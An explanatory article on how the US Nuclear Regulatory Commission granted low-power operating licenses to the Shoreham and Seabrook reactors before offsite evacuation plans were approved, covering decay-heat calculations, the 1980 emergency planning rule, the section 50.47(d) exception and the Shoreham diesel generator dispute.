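# Low-Power Operating Licenses at Shoreham and Seabrook as Partial Authorization

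## What was a low-power license, and what did a reactor still need after it?

A low-power license from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, allowed an electric company to load fuel into a finished reactor and test it at no more than five percent of rated power. Rated power is the maximum heat output for which the NRC licenses a reactor. In the 1980s, companies sought low-power licenses while opponents were still fighting full-power operation before the NRC's hearing boards. The license was a partial authorization because the NRC permitted limited operation before deciding whether to allow full power. Shoreham, on Long Island in New York, and Seabrook, on the New Hampshire coast, both went through this stage. At both plants, the main open dispute was whether people living nearby could evacuate in time after an accident.

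### From construction permit to operating license

A company that wanted to run a power reactor in this period needed a construction permit and later an operating license, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process*. (The agency introduced a combined license in 1989, too late for either plant.) An NRC brochure explains that the agency issued the construction permit after reviewing the preliminary design and proposed site. It did not have to settle every safety question first. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, could let a company build an experimental reactor without a definitive finding that it would be safe, because the company would have to meet a stricter safety standard before running it.

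The hardest questions could therefore wait until the plant was built. Hansell wrote in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proceedings*, a 1982 guide for people contesting licenses, that a company would have spent more than a billion dollars by then. Hansell thought no agency would want to be "the architect of a 'white elephant'", a phrase from Justice William Douglas's dissent in the 1961 case. As of 1982, the NRC had never refused a license for a power plant.

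Hansell, a former assistant attorney general of Illinois, was not a neutral observer. The hearings themselves may also explain a record without refusals, because they could push the staff and the company to fix a fault before anyone had to rule on it. At the planned Black Fox plant in Oklahoma, for example, opponents drew attention to a permit that would have allowed radioactive discharges into a river three miles above the water intake of a Tulsa suburb. Companies also cancelled plants for their own reasons. The owner of the Bailly plant, twenty miles from Chicago, already had its construction permit but cancelled as costs rose and the need for power shrank.

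Opponents could join a licensing case as intervenors, which made them parties to it. A state, a county or a citizens' group had to show that the outcome could affect its interests, and had to set out its contentions, the specific issues it disputed. A three-member licensing board then heard the evidence. The board usually consisted of a lawyer, who served as chair, a nuclear engineer and an environmental scientist. The NRC's staff, who had already reviewed the application, was also a party.

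According to an NRC study of the system, an appeal board reviewed most licensing-board decisions as a matter of course, and the Commission, the NRC's five commissioners, could then choose to take up the case. Appeal boards existed from 1972 until the NRC abolished them in June 1991. A losing party could go on to appeal to the federal courts, but Hansell warned that judges tended to defer to the Commission on technical matters and to overturn its decisions only on points of law.

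### Operation short of full power

Such a case could run for years, and a finished reactor earned nothing while the company waited. Under section 50.57(c) of the NRC's rules (Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 50.57 Issuance of operating license*), an applicant with a hearing pending may request a license for testing at up to one percent of full power and for "further operations short of full power operation". Other parties have a right to be heard, but only on contentions relevant to the activity requested. If any party objects, the presiding officer, which in the 1980s meant a licensing board, must make findings on the disputed matters before the license is issued, and a senior NRC official makes the remaining findings. The NRC has amended the section several times since 1970, but Hansell described the same right to be heard in 1982.

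That paragraph does not mention five percent. Operation at that level fell under "further operations", and Hansell already gave about five percent as the usual ceiling. Congress set the same limit in a separate law, the U.S. Code's *§ 2242. Temporary operating license*, which capped a plant's first temporary license at 5 percent of rated thermal power. A temporary license was different from a low-power license under section 50.57(c), although a company could seek either one before the final decision.

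No special statute covered low-power licenses under section 50.57(c). The NRC relied on its general power to issue operating licenses, so Hansell argued that an applicant had to meet the same standards as for any other operating license. Hansell therefore thought a board should resolve most contentions before any fuel was loaded, except those that would be resolved by the tests themselves. Hansell also thought that companies asked for low-power licenses "more as a matter of politics than of policy", because a fueled reactor was one step nearer to running. That is probably too dismissive, because operators do have to measure how a new core behaves, check the control rods and instruments, and train their crews before they raise the power, and finding faults early gives them time to fix them.

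After the tests, the owner needed a full-power license to run the reactor above five percent of full power. To issue one, the NRC had to find that the company had substantially completed the plant in line with its application, that the company was technically qualified to run it, and that there was reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public. In the 1980s the NRC also had to make a finding about the safety of people outside the plant, which its rules had not required a decade earlier.

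### Heat, fission products and shutdown

That newer requirement grew out of an accident in a reactor that had already shut down, which some reactor physics helps to explain. Engineers rate a reactor by the heat its core produces, in thermal megawatts. A plant turns roughly a third of this heat into electricity, so a reactor rated at 3,000 thermal megawatts supplies about 1,000 megawatts to the grid. Five percent of that rating is 150 thermal megawatts, a lot of heat but too little for normal commercial generation. Engineers measure a core's use in effective full-power hours, each equal to the energy released in one hour at full power. A reactor running at five percent takes twenty hours to accumulate one.

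The heat comes from a chain reaction. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the split releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. When, on average, exactly one neutron from each split causes another, the reaction continues at a steady rate, and engineers call the reactor critical. Operators change the rate by moving control rods, which absorb neutrons, or by other means that depend on the design. A critical reactor can run at a tiny fraction of a percent of rated power or at full power.

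Fission splits nuclei into fragments called fission products, many of which are intensely radioactive. Workers can handle fresh uranium fuel with modest protection, but after a sustained chain reaction they need heavy shielding. Iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity in eight days, builds up to a level that depends on the reactor's recent power. Cesium-137, with a half-life of thirty years, accumulates roughly in proportion to the total energy the core has released. These substances are normally held in by metal tubes around the fuel, a steel reactor vessel and, in American power plants, a containment building.

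Fission products also give off heat as they decay, and operators cannot switch this decay heat off. Its size depends on how hard and how long the reactor has run. A common approximation, which goes back to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, is

P / P₀ ≈ 0.0622 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

where P is the decay heat, P₀ the reactor's power before shutdown, T the time it had run at that power and t the time since it stopped, both in seconds. For the 3,000-megawatt reactor after a year at full power, the formula gives about 30 megawatts one hour after shutdown. After a week at five percent, it gives a little over 1 megawatt. If cooling water fails to carry the heat away, the fuel can overheat and melt.

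### Three Mile Island and the offsite emergency plan

Decay heat wrecked Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. The chain reaction stopped within seconds of the first fault, but a relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and a large part of the core melted. Little radioactivity reached the surroundings, but officials were unsure for days whether people should leave. The governor advised pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave, and far more people than that left.

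The NRC began a formal reconsideration of emergency planning in June 1979. In August 1980, after four regional workshops and more than 200 comment letters, the Commission published a new rule, which Cutchin (1980), a lawyer for the NRC's staff, forwarded to a licensing board that month. Before the Three Mile Island accident, states could choose whether to seek the NRC's agreement to their emergency plans, and no license depended on it. The Commission now concluded that a good site and engineered safety features were not enough, and that someone also had to be able to protect the public during an accident. From November 1980, the NRC could not issue an operating license unless it found reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in an emergency. The finding had to cover willingness as well as ability, because a sound plan was of little use if the people named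 in it would not carry it out.

The rule required an offsite emergency plan to cover two zones around the plant. The first zone extended about ten miles and covered exposure to the plume, the cloud of radioactive material that might drift from a damaged reactor. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes this exposure as coming from radiation emitted by the cloud and its deposits, and from inhalation. The second zone extended about fifty miles and covered contaminated food and water. Planners could adjust the boundaries to local roads, terrain and population.

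The rule listed sixteen standards for the plans on and off the site. Among other things, planners had to:

- assign responsibility for each part of the response, with staff to keep it going around the clock;
- set up a way to alert people throughout the ten-mile zone, designed to finish the first notification within 15 minutes of the authorities' deciding on it or hearing from the plant;
- prepare a range of protective actions, which in practice meant sheltering indoors and evacuation;
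- arrange medical care for people who were both injured and contaminated;
- train those who would respond, and hold regular exercises.

The industry complained about the 15-minute requirement, and the Commission conceded that the technical basis for it was open to dispute. The Commission kept the requirement because street-by-street warning took hours, while a severe accident might leave much less time.

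Much of this work was more than a power company could do alone. Police direct traffic, counties run shelters and road crews, and elected officials order people to leave. An applicant therefore had to submit state and local emergency plans along with its own. FEMA judged whether the government plans were adequate and workable. The NRC judged the company's onsite plan and then made the overall finding. In a licensing hearing, FEMA's view was presumed correct unless another party could rebut it.

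Some commenters on the draft pointed out that a governor or county could stop a reactor by declining to plan for emergencies. The Commission acknowledged that inaction by state and local governments might restrict some plants. It replied that these governments already had comparable powers through zoning and the regulation of electricity rates, but acknowledged that those powers usually involved a single decision about a site, while emergency planning required a commitment renewed every year. The Commission also expected state and local officials to cooperate as partners, but this expectation was not met at either Shoreham or Seabrook.

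The commissioners' rule, in the version Cutchin forwarded, still let an applicant argue that a plan's deficiencies were not significant for the plant in question, that interim measures made up for them, or that other compelling reasons favored operation. The current text, *§ 50.47 Emergency plans* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also sets out how the NRC is to judge a utility plan, an offsite emergency plan that the plant's owner writes because state or local government has refused to take part. It also lets the NRC license fuel loading and tests at up to five percent power without any finding on offsite plans, on the reasoning that a reactor at such low power poses much less danger to its neighbors. The 1980 rule had no such exception, and Hansell read it as requiring emergency plans before any operating license, including a low-power one.

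### Shoreham and Seabrook

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) built Shoreham between 1973 and 1984 on the north shore of Long Island, less than 60 miles from Manhattan. General Electric designed the plant's boiling water reactor to produce about 820 megawatts of electricity. In this type of reactor, water boils inside the reactor vessel and the steam goes straight to the turbine. Suffolk County, where the plant stood, New York State under Governor Mario Cuomo, and about two dozen local groups opposed the plant. Much of their argument was that anyone leaving Long Island by road has to go west through New York City.

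Seabrook's lead owner was the Public Service Company of New Hampshire, which shared the project with other New England utilities. They planned two Westinghouse pressurized water reactors but cancelled the second in 1984. The remaining unit now produces about 1,244 megawatts of electricity. The plant is about 40 miles north of Boston, and its ten-mile zone reaches into six Massachusetts towns. Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis opposed the plant, as did several New Hampshire towns and citizens' groups such as the Seacoast Anti-Pollution League. After construction began, the League asked the NRC to consider other sites, and it lost in federal court in 1979.

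LILCO tested Shoreham at low power and later obtained a full-power license, but never ran the plant commercially. A state authority took it over and had it dismantled. Seabrook received its full-power license in 1990, after low-power tests, and still supplies electricity to New England.

After the low-power tests, the NRC could still legally refuse full power to either plant. It is less clear whether refusal remained a practical option once the fuel was loaded, the core was radioactive and billions of dollars had been spent.

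## Why could a reactor be tested before its emergency plans were approved?

The emergency planning rule of 1980 left little room for testing a reactor while its offsite plans were in dispute. On September 30, 1981, the NRC's staff proposed loosening the rule to let companies load fuel and run a reactor at up to five percent of rated power without any federal finding on offsite plans. William Dircks, the staff's executive director for operations, sent the final wording to the commissioners the following March in *Final Amendment to 10 CFR Part 50 and to Appendix E* (Dircks 1982). The commissioners approved it, and the NRC published it as section 50.47(d) of its rules on July 13, 1982.

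Two licensing boards had already reached a similar result in California, at Diablo Canyon in 1981 and San Onofre in 1982. According to the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (1984) on Shoreham, the NRC's staff understood those rulings to allow lighter emergency planning at low power, as long as the public had at least as much protection as it would have at full power with every requirement met.

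Under the new paragraph, neither FEMA nor the NRC had to review offsite plans before the NRC issued a low-power license. The company still needed an acceptable onsite plan, and in 1988, after a dispute over warning sirens at Seabrook, the NRC's *Emergency Planning and Preparedness Requirements for Nuclear Power Plant Fuel Loading* clarified what else the agency would check. Most new reactors went through this low-power stage. The NRC's staff explained, in discussing Shoreham's expected completion in June 1983, that the license a company received at the end of construction generally covered fuel loading and operation at up to five percent of full power.

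### Less heat and more time

The Commission's main argument was that testing would pose little risk to neighbors because "the fission product inventory during low power testing is much less" than at higher power. It said the core would hold fewer fission products because the power level would be low and the period of operation short. Massachusetts Attorney General Francis Bellotti quoted this argument in *Petition of Attorney General Francis X. Bellotti to Revoke Regulation 50.47(d)* (1986) and disputed the assumption that the period would be short.

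A new reactor contains no fission products before its first chain reaction, so its fuel gives off no decay heat. At Shoreham nobody contested the company's account of fuel loading, and the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board accepted it as fact. Workers could have drained the reactor vessel and left it dry indefinitely without harming the fuel. The plant's safety analysis covered 38 kinds of accident or disturbance. Of these, 18 could not happen during fuel loading, six would not produce the effects that the analysis dealt with, and the other 14 would have trivial consequences. A brief chain reaction at 0.001 percent of rated power, with the reactor still cold, added very little to the danger. The hazard began to matter when the operators heated the reactor and raised its power to about one percent, and then to five percent.

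Shoreham's reactor had a rating of 2,436 thermal megawatts, which is enough to work out how much decay heat was at stake. Engineers use slightly different constants in the Way-Wigner approximation. With 0.066, a little higher than the value in the earlier formula, it reads

P(t) = 0.066 × P₀ × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

One hour after shutdown, t is 3,600 seconds and the first term in the brackets is 0.194. If the reactor has run for a year at full power, T is about 31.5 million seconds and the second term is 0.032. Multiplying the difference, 0.163, by 0.066 and by 2,436 megawatts gives about 26 megawatts of heat.

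After three months at five percent power, P₀ is 121.8 megawatts and T is about 7.8 million seconds. The second term rises to 0.042, which gives about 1.2 megawatts of decay heat, roughly one twenty-first of the full-power figure of 26 megawatts. Almost all of the reduction comes from the lower power, and the shorter run reduces the heat by only about another six percent. At atmospheric pressure, 26 megawatts would boil away about 42 metric tons of water an hour, and 1.2 megawatts about two tons.

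A reactor run at low power also contains less radioactive material, though the reduction varies by substance. At five percent power, iodine-131 settles at about a twentieth of its full-power level. Three months at five percent power equals 4.5 effective full-power days, so the core would hold about one-eightieth as much cesium-137 as after a year at full power.

A reactor running at low power produces less heat, which gives operators longer to respond to an accident. If a pipe broke and cooling water escaped just as the outside electricity failed, they would need another source of power for the emergency pumps. The Shoreham licensing board had to decide how soon the pumps must have power to keep the fuel's metal cladding below the NRC's limit of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. At one percent power, the board recorded a time of 370 minutes. At five percent, LILCO calculated 86 minutes and the NRC's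 staff at least 55. By contrast, the NRC's general design rule requires one outside circuit to be ready within a few seconds of such a break.

Fifty-five minutes is long enough to start a spare generator but probably too short to improvise the evacuation of a ten-mile zone with no working plan. Radioactive material would still have to escape the reactor vessel and the containment before it reached anyone, however. The safety case therefore depends on the claims that the operators would very probably stop an accident in time and that, if they failed, much less radioactive material would escape than at full power, but it does not rule out fuel melting at five percent power.

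On July 14, 1982, the day after the rule came out, a lawyer asked the NRC for the documents in which it had examined the risks of low-power operation. The lawyer's firm, Kirkpatrick, Lockhart, Hill, Christopher & Phillips, also represented Suffolk County against Shoreham. The NRC referred the lawyer to the safety evaluation reports cited in its notice of the rule. These reports are the staff's reviews of particular plants.

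### Why the Commission would not make a forecast

Section 50.47(d) did not address plants that seemed unlikely ever to satisfy the full planning rule. The licensing board raised this question at Shoreham in 1983, without a request from either side, after Suffolk County had refused to adopt any emergency plan for the plant. According to Suffolk County's *Motion to Defer Commission Action* (1983), the board told the Commission on April 20 that the exception should not apply in these circumstances. The board wanted the company not to load fuel until the coming hearing on emergency planning could support a finding that adequate offsite preparedness "can and will be developed".

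At a meeting on June 28, the commissioners indicated that they might vote three to two on June 30 to overrule the board. Suffolk County objected that no party had yet argued the question before the board or the Commission, and asked for time to file briefs. It also had new evidence about LILCO's emergency plans. LILCO had submitted five alternative plans, but the board had set aside four because they relied on governments that had refused to take part. The fifth relied on company employees alone, and FEMA found 34 inadequacies in it, including that LILCO had no police powers to direct traffic or order people along particular routes. The county called low-power operation under these conditions "a futile act".

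The Commission rejected the board's suggestion in a 1983 decision, CLI-83-17, and restated its reasons in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985), when it allowed further testing at Shoreham. It read section 50.47(d) as an unqualified permission. A company that met the requirements for low power could have its license, and nobody had to predict that a full-power license would follow.

The Commission also had a practical reason for allowing the tests. The outcome is uncertain in every contested full-power case, and section 50.57(c) allows low-power operation while the hearing is still going on. If doubt about the outcome were enough to stop the tests, opponents could raise it in any contested case, and the board would have to hold what the Commission called "a limited full power hearing" before issuing the low-power license. At Shoreham, that hearing would have covered roads, police powers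 and the willingness of local officials, and the board would have had to consider them all again afterward. By the time the company had permission to test, a full-power decision might have been close, and the separate license would have lost most of its use.

This is a good argument against requiring a forecast in every case. It is less convincing for Shoreham, where the county had already voted not to adopt or carry out a plan. A board might decide an ordinary technical dispute for either side after hearing the experts, but here the company needed elected officials to change their minds or a ruling that it could manage without them. The Commission refused to draw this distinction, saying in 1984 that controversy over offsite planning was no different from controversy over any other contested full-power issue.

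The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1984), known as CLI-84-9, addressed whether low-power testing at Shoreham required further environmental study. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the effects of major actions and reasonable alternatives to them. The NRC had published such a study of Shoreham in 1977, assuming that the plant would run commercially. Suffolk County argued that the agency now also had to consider the foreseeable possibility that the reactor would be tested but never run at full power. The Commission answered that low-power operation was only a small step toward full power, and that its effects were a small part of those already studied. It also considered the dispute over emergency planning too speculative to count as a change in circumstances.

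Two of the five commissioners disagreed. James Asselstine accepted that low-power licenses normally needed no separate study, but thought that Shoreham was much more likely to be refused full power than it had been in 1977. He wanted the NRC at least to weigh the cost of contaminating a plant that might never exceed five percent power against the benefit of the tests. He wrote that by declining, the Commission was in effect saying that there was no reasonable possibility of refusal. Victor Gilinsky called it "irresponsible to permit the plant to become irradiated" without that comparison.

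Asselstine had found a weakness in the ruling. Low-power operation is a small part of full-power operation only if full-power operation follows. The majority said it was making no forecast, but its environmental argument depended on the plant eventually going into service.

The prospects for a full-power license looked worse after February 20, 1985, when a New York court ruled that LILCO had no legal authority to carry out its emergency plan. Two weeks later, Suffolk County and New York State argued in their *Renewal of Request for NRC Supplementation of the Shoreham FEIS* (1985) that a refusal was no longer speculative. But a federal appeals court declined to block the low-power license that July, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Cuomo v. NRC* (1985) reports.

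### Fuel used for nothing

If the NRC eventually refused full power, the tests would have left behind a radioactive plant and spent fuel for no benefit. Normally this risk was small. Dale Bridenbaugh and Gregory Minor, former General Electric engineers who advised Suffolk County, looked at 15 plants that received low-power licenses between March 1979 and June 1984 and went on to full power. On average, the full-power license came less than five months after the low-power one. Bridenbaugh and Minor thought the best time for low-power tests was shortly before full-power operation, when a company could reliably expect to use the results.

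Bridenbaugh and Minor set out the costs for Shoreham in a 1985 affidavit, which Bellotti later attached to his petition. LILCO had paid about $65 million for the fuel. In February 1985 it had run a chain reaction at 0.001 percent power for about 36 hours, releasing 0.00036 megawatt-days per ton of fuel. The two engineers believed that other plants might still buy fuel that had been used so little. Sixty days at five percent power would release more than 70 megawatt-days per ton, about 200,000 times as much, and they thought this would wipe out the fuel's resale value.

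Yet 70 megawatt-days is less than half a percent of the 15,000 that each ton of fuel was designed to deliver. The company would lose nearly all of the fuel's market value while using hardly any of its energy. Low-power testing was therefore an awkward partial step, because much of the financial loss would come in the first weeks.

The engineers added at least $2 million to $6 million for control rods, instruments and other parts that LILCO could have sold to similar plants. They estimated that storing and disposing of the spent fuel would cost $20 million to $30 million, and other radioactive parts would also need to be removed. The engineers worked for an opponent of the plant, and their estimate of the loss assumed that there were buyers for the unused fuel. Still, no later hearing could reverse the effects they described.

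The engineers also doubted that the tests would teach LILCO much. The company had said that it would operate and test 54 systems as it raised the power to five percent. By their count, it had already checked 41 of them, and five more depended on the main turbine, which probably would not get enough steam to turn. That left only eight systems for the tests to check. In his dissent from the NRC's 1985 order, Asselstine similarly wrote that operators of a boiling water reactor like Shoreham needed to reach 20 percent power or more to do substantial testing.

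The Commission's majority thought that finding problems early had value in itself. It said it would give no weight to any economic gain or loss that depended on a guess about the full-power decision, and it dismissed the argument about wasted fuel for that reason. But the majority did not apply this rule evenly. Finding a fault early is useful mainly if the plant will later run at full power. The majority counted that benefit but left out the cost of the wasted fuel if the plant never did.

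### The expired law

Massachusetts brought a broader challenge over Seabrook. In his petition of July 2, 1986, Bellotti asked the NRC to revoke section 50.47(d), or at least not to apply it to that plant. He relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which gives affected parties a right to a hearing on every issue material to an operating license. He argued that if the company could irradiate the reactor before a hearing on evacuation, the hearing would come too late to protect that right, because radiation would already have reached the fuel, the plant and some of its workers.

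Congress had twice passed emergency legislation that let the NRC issue a temporary low-power license before finishing the full hearing. The last of that authority expired on December 31, 1983. Bellotti argued that the NRC was still doing by regulation what Congress had allowed only temporarily.

This argument has some force, but section 50.57(c), unlike the temporary scheme, keeps the right to be heard before low-power operation on matters relevant to that license. The dispute was therefore about whether evacuation plans were relevant to a reactor running at five percent power. If section 50.47(d) correctly treated them as irrelevant, nobody lost a hearing the law entitled them to.

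FEMA's description of the temporary scheme, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also favors Bellotti. By that account, a company could not petition for a temporary license until someone had submitted a state, local or utility emergency plan. Congress had therefore required a plan even when it allowed licensing before the hearing was finished, whereas Section 50.47(d) required no finding on offsite plans.

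Bellotti's fallback argument was about Seabrook itself. The NRC had justified the exception partly on the grounds that testing usually took only a few months. But five of the six Massachusetts towns in the ten-mile zone had voted not to take part in planning, and Governor Dukakis had suspended the state's own work after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, so the wait for full power could last a year or more. Gordon Thompson, a consultant to the state, warned that running for a long time at five percent power could build up enough decay heat to damage the core if cooling failed. Once the fuel grew hot enough, its zirconium cladding would react with steam and release additional heat comparable to the amount needed to melt the fuel. The concern about long running was realistic, because LILCO had predicted that if full power came much later than planned, it would need to run Shoreham often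 at five percent to reactivate the neutron sources used to start the reactor.

The decay-heat formula only partly supports this point. An hour after shutdown, a reactor of Shoreham's size would produce about 1.3 megawatts of heat if it had run for a full year at five percent power, and 1.2 megawatts if it had run for three months. The early danger of overheating would hardly change. But after a year the core would hold about four times as much cesium-137, so a release could contaminate land more seriously.

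Bellotti also pointed out that the Chernobyl reactor was at only about six percent of rated power when the accident happened, and that the authorities evacuated everyone within 18 miles. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Chernobyl's core was full of fission products from long operation at high power, while a new core in its first low-power tests would hold only a tiny fraction as much. Chernobyl's power also surged far above the normal maximum within seconds. The accident did show that a reactor at low power can still have a severe accident, since its design and history matter too.

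Dukakis had written to the company the week before, asking it to delay fuel loading until it knew whether Seabrook would qualify for full power, partly because contamination could rule out converting the site to another fuel. He wrote that Shoreham was already caught in this "trap". Edward Brown, who ran the Seabrook project, replied that there was no evidence of any risk to the public from testing at up to five percent power, and that the NRC did not require finished offsite plans at this stage. The company went ahead with its preparations. The NRC amended section 50.47(d) in 1988 but left its central exception in place.

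### The exception in 2026

That exception was still law in the summer of 2026. *Emergency plans* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, was current to July 13 and still makes the requirement for offsite findings subject to paragraph (d). A provision in Appendix E, which CustomsMobile last checked for updates on August 26, also exempts licenses limited to five percent of rated power. CLI-83-17 and CLI-84-9 rest on paragraph (d), so the reading that no forecast is necessary still has its legal basis.

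Section 50.47 and its five percent exception now also apply to licenses under Part 53, a newer set of rules for licensing reactors. The NRC has also written separate emergency planning rules for small reactors and new reactor types, but these do not cover light-water reactors of more than 1,000 thermal megawatts. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations by November 2026. By late August, the agency had not removed the exception, so a company building a reactor the size of Shoreham could still apply to test it before anyone had approved an evacuation plan.

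## How did Shoreham get its low-power license?

Even with the exception for offsite emergency plans, LILCO waited more than two years for lasting permission to run Shoreham at five percent power. It applied on June 8, 1983, soon after the licensing board had finished taking evidence on everything except offsite emergency planning, and got that permission in July 1985. A dispute about backup electricity took up most of the wait.

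### The diesel generators

A reactor that has shut down makes no electricity, but the pumps that cool it in an emergency still need some. The NRC's General Design Criterion 17, a basic engineering rule for power reactors, therefore requires two supplies, one from the grid and one on the site. Each must be able to keep the core cool without the other, and the onsite supply must still work if any one part of it fails. Companies usually meet the onsite requirement with diesel generators that start automatically. When the reactor is running at full power, the generators must be able to start within seconds, because a core that loses its water exceeds the NRC's safety margins after about 30 seconds.

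LILCO had bought three diesel generators from Transamerica Delaval. They had problems in testing, and on June 22, 1983, the board agreed to hear a new contention from Suffolk County about them. In August the crankshaft of one engine broke. On September 21 the board, chaired by Lawrence Brenner, decided many other issues in LILCO's favor, but it withheld the low-power license until LILCO could show that the diesels were good enough for operation at up to five percent power.

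Within days of the break, LILCO hired a firm of failure analysts. LILCO took all three engines apart, fitted crankshafts of an improved design and began a review of the engines that eventually involved more than 120 people. It also bought three diesel generators from another maker, Colt Industries, and started preparing the site for them in November 1983. It expected to finish installing and testing them in May 1985. In February 1984 Brenner told the parties that LILCO was free to propose another way to qualify for low power in the meantime.

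### Four phases and a substitute supply

LILCO did so on March 20, 1984. It argued that it could test the reactor safely without the Delaval engines, and offered a 20-megawatt gas turbine and four 2.5-megawatt mobile diesel generators built by General Motors. A New England power company had used the mobile diesels to meet peak demand. All of the machines would start automatically if the grid failed. They stood on the Shoreham site but did not meet the NRC's standards for onsite safety equipment, so everyone treated them as offsite power for licensing purposes, which meant that Shoreham would legally be running with no onsite supply.

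The company also divided the tests into four phases. The table is based on *Long Island Lighting Company's Proposed Findings of Fact* (1984), and the heat output was calculated from Shoreham's rating of 2,436 thermal megawatts.

| Phase | Highest power | State of the reactor | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | Cold, with no chain reaction | Loading fuel over at least 12 days; testing control rods and instruments |
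| II | 0.001 percent (about 24 kilowatts) | Cold, with brief chain reactions | Checking the fuel calculations; recording the positions of cold pipes |
| III | About 1 percent (24 megawatts) | Heated to operating temperature and pressure | Measuring how pipes expand; starting the steam-driven emergency pumps |
| IV | 5 percent (122 megawatts) | Hot, with repeated cooling and reheating | Running those pumps at full reactor pressure; testing steam valves; calibrating instruments |

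During Phase II the core would give off about as much heat as a household furnace. Each chain reaction would last no more than five minutes, and the operators would begin inserting control rods when the neutron count reached a set level. In Phase IV a valve would send the steam past the main turbine, and the operators would use the valve's position to check that power stayed below five percent.

Dividing the work this way helped LILCO because the case for needing backup power was weakest in the first two phases. Even if the company lost the argument over Phases III and IV, it could still load fuel and start a chain reaction.

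### The expedited hearing

LILCO's motion reached the NRC late in the afternoon of March 20. Earlier that day, NRC chairman Nunzio Palladino had sent his colleagues a memo about the case. Commissioner James Asselstine said the memo urged quick action on a low-power license that LILCO had not yet requested. Palladino said it warned of delays at Shoreham and at the Limerick plant in Pennsylvania and proposed a special meeting about them.

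Palladino had also held a meeting on March 16 with senior staff, the NRC's general counsel and Judge Cotter, who headed the panel that supplied members for licensing boards. The staff had just raised its estimate of licensing delays from seven months to fourteen, largely because of Shoreham, and Palladino wanted to know whether the NRC could move faster. On March 30 Cotter set up a new board under Marshall Miller to hear only LILCO's motion, explaining that members of Brenner's board were busy with Limerick. Three boards were now handling parts of the Shoreham case, including one that was already hearing the dispute over emergency planning. On April 6 Miller's board announced that its hearing would open on April 24.

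The commissioners discussed all this in private on April 23. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Discussion of Shoreham Licensing Proceeding* (1984), a transcript of the meeting, shows that two of them were uneasy. Asselstine objected that the staff, a party to the case, had discussed the scope of a low-power hearing with Cotter and Palladino without notice to New York or Suffolk County. Victor Gilinsky asked whether the NRC had been setting up a board before there was a motion. Palladino replied that he had chosen neither the new board nor its schedule. Martin Malsch, one of the Commission's lawyers, said he had warned Cotter about how a new board would look, and that Cotter had gone ahead anyway.

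Palladino's answer is sound on the formal point. Cotter appointed the board ten days after LILCO filed, and he had a scheduling reason. But Palladino had pressed for speed before LILCO filed its motion, and he remained on the case and voted on it the following February.

Miller's board had also adopted a standard that favored LILCO. It proposed to allow the tests if the public would be at least as well protected at low power without approved diesels as at full power with them. Gilinsky saw that this conflicted with the emergency planning exception, which assumed that low power was less dangerous than full power. If LILCO could also use that lower danger to justify running without proper backup power, the risk to neighbors might be as high as at full power, and they would have no approved evacuation plan.

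New York and Suffolk County complained that the schedule was too tight and prepared to go to court. The hearing opened on April 24 in Hauppauge, on Long Island. The next day a federal district court in Washington temporarily stopped it, and on April 30 the Commission suspended it as well.

### CLI-84-8 and its two tests

After hearing the parties on May 7, the Commission issued an order, CLI-84-8, on May 16, 1984. It ruled that Criterion 17 applied to low-power operation and set aside the part of Miller's April order that conflicted with this ruling. If LILCO wanted to test without a qualified onsite supply, it would have to ask for an exemption. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Staff Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (1984) reproduces the two things that LILCO then had to show:

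- that at the power levels it wanted, operation would be "as safe" with its proposed equipment as with a fully qualified onsite supply;
- that "exigent circumstances" favored making an exception.

Miller's board had compared low-power operation without the diesels to full-power operation with them. Under the "as safe as" test, the Commission instead compared it to low-power operation with the diesels, so the smaller hazard of low power could no longer make up for weaker equipment.

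To decide whether circumstances were exigent, the board was to weigh the equities, or considerations of fairness on each side. The Commission named six: the stage the plant had reached, financial or economic hardship, inconsistencies in the rules, the company's good-faith efforts to comply, the public interest in keeping to the rules, and the importance of the issue to safety. It said these equities had no bearing on the separate finding that the public would be safe, so a company's financial trouble could help its request but could not excuse a risk.

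The NRC staff thought the Commission was asking more of LILCO than of other companies. For more than two decades, the staff had let plants start at low power with some equipment that didn't meet the rules, attaching license conditions that set a deadline for fixing it. It had reserved formal exemptions for long-term or permanent departures from the rules. In July 1984 it told the Commission that the two Shoreham tests were entirely new.

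### Were the substitutes "as safe"?

LILCO applied for the exemption on May 22. It also asked the board to approve Phases I and II without a hearing, since nobody disputed that a core with little or no decay heat needed no emergency cooling. The board refused on July 24, on the staff's advice that CLI-84-8 required an exemption for every phase. It reversed its position on September 5, reasoning that Criterion 17 requires only enough power to perform the safety functions, so a plant without power meets the criterion when those functions need none. In November the Commission allowed a license covering the first two phases, without prejudice to later decisions, and the NRC issued it on December 7, 1984. LILCO finished loading fuel on January 19, 1985.

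The board held a hearing on Phases III and IV from July 30 to August 7, 1984. Suffolk County and New York called no witness to dispute the staff's figure of 55 minutes for restoring power after the worst accident at five percent power. Instead, they challenged LILCO's substitute power sources and argued that the board should compare them point by point with qualified diesels. Qualified diesels could supply the pumps in about 15 seconds, while the substitutes might take half an hour.

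The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board conceded in its October 29, 1984 decision that LILCO's substitute equipment offered "unquestionably a lesser margin of safety". It still found the equipment as safe as qualified diesels, because it asked only whether the equipment would do the job in time. Wayne Hodges, an NRC engineer, had testified that the fuel's metal cladding would reach 1,086 degrees Fahrenheit if the mobile diesels took 30 minutes, compared with 550 degrees if qualified diesels started at once. Both temperatures were far below the NRC's 2,200-degree limit. Hodges compared the difference to crossing a four-lane bridge in the outside lane instead of the inside one.

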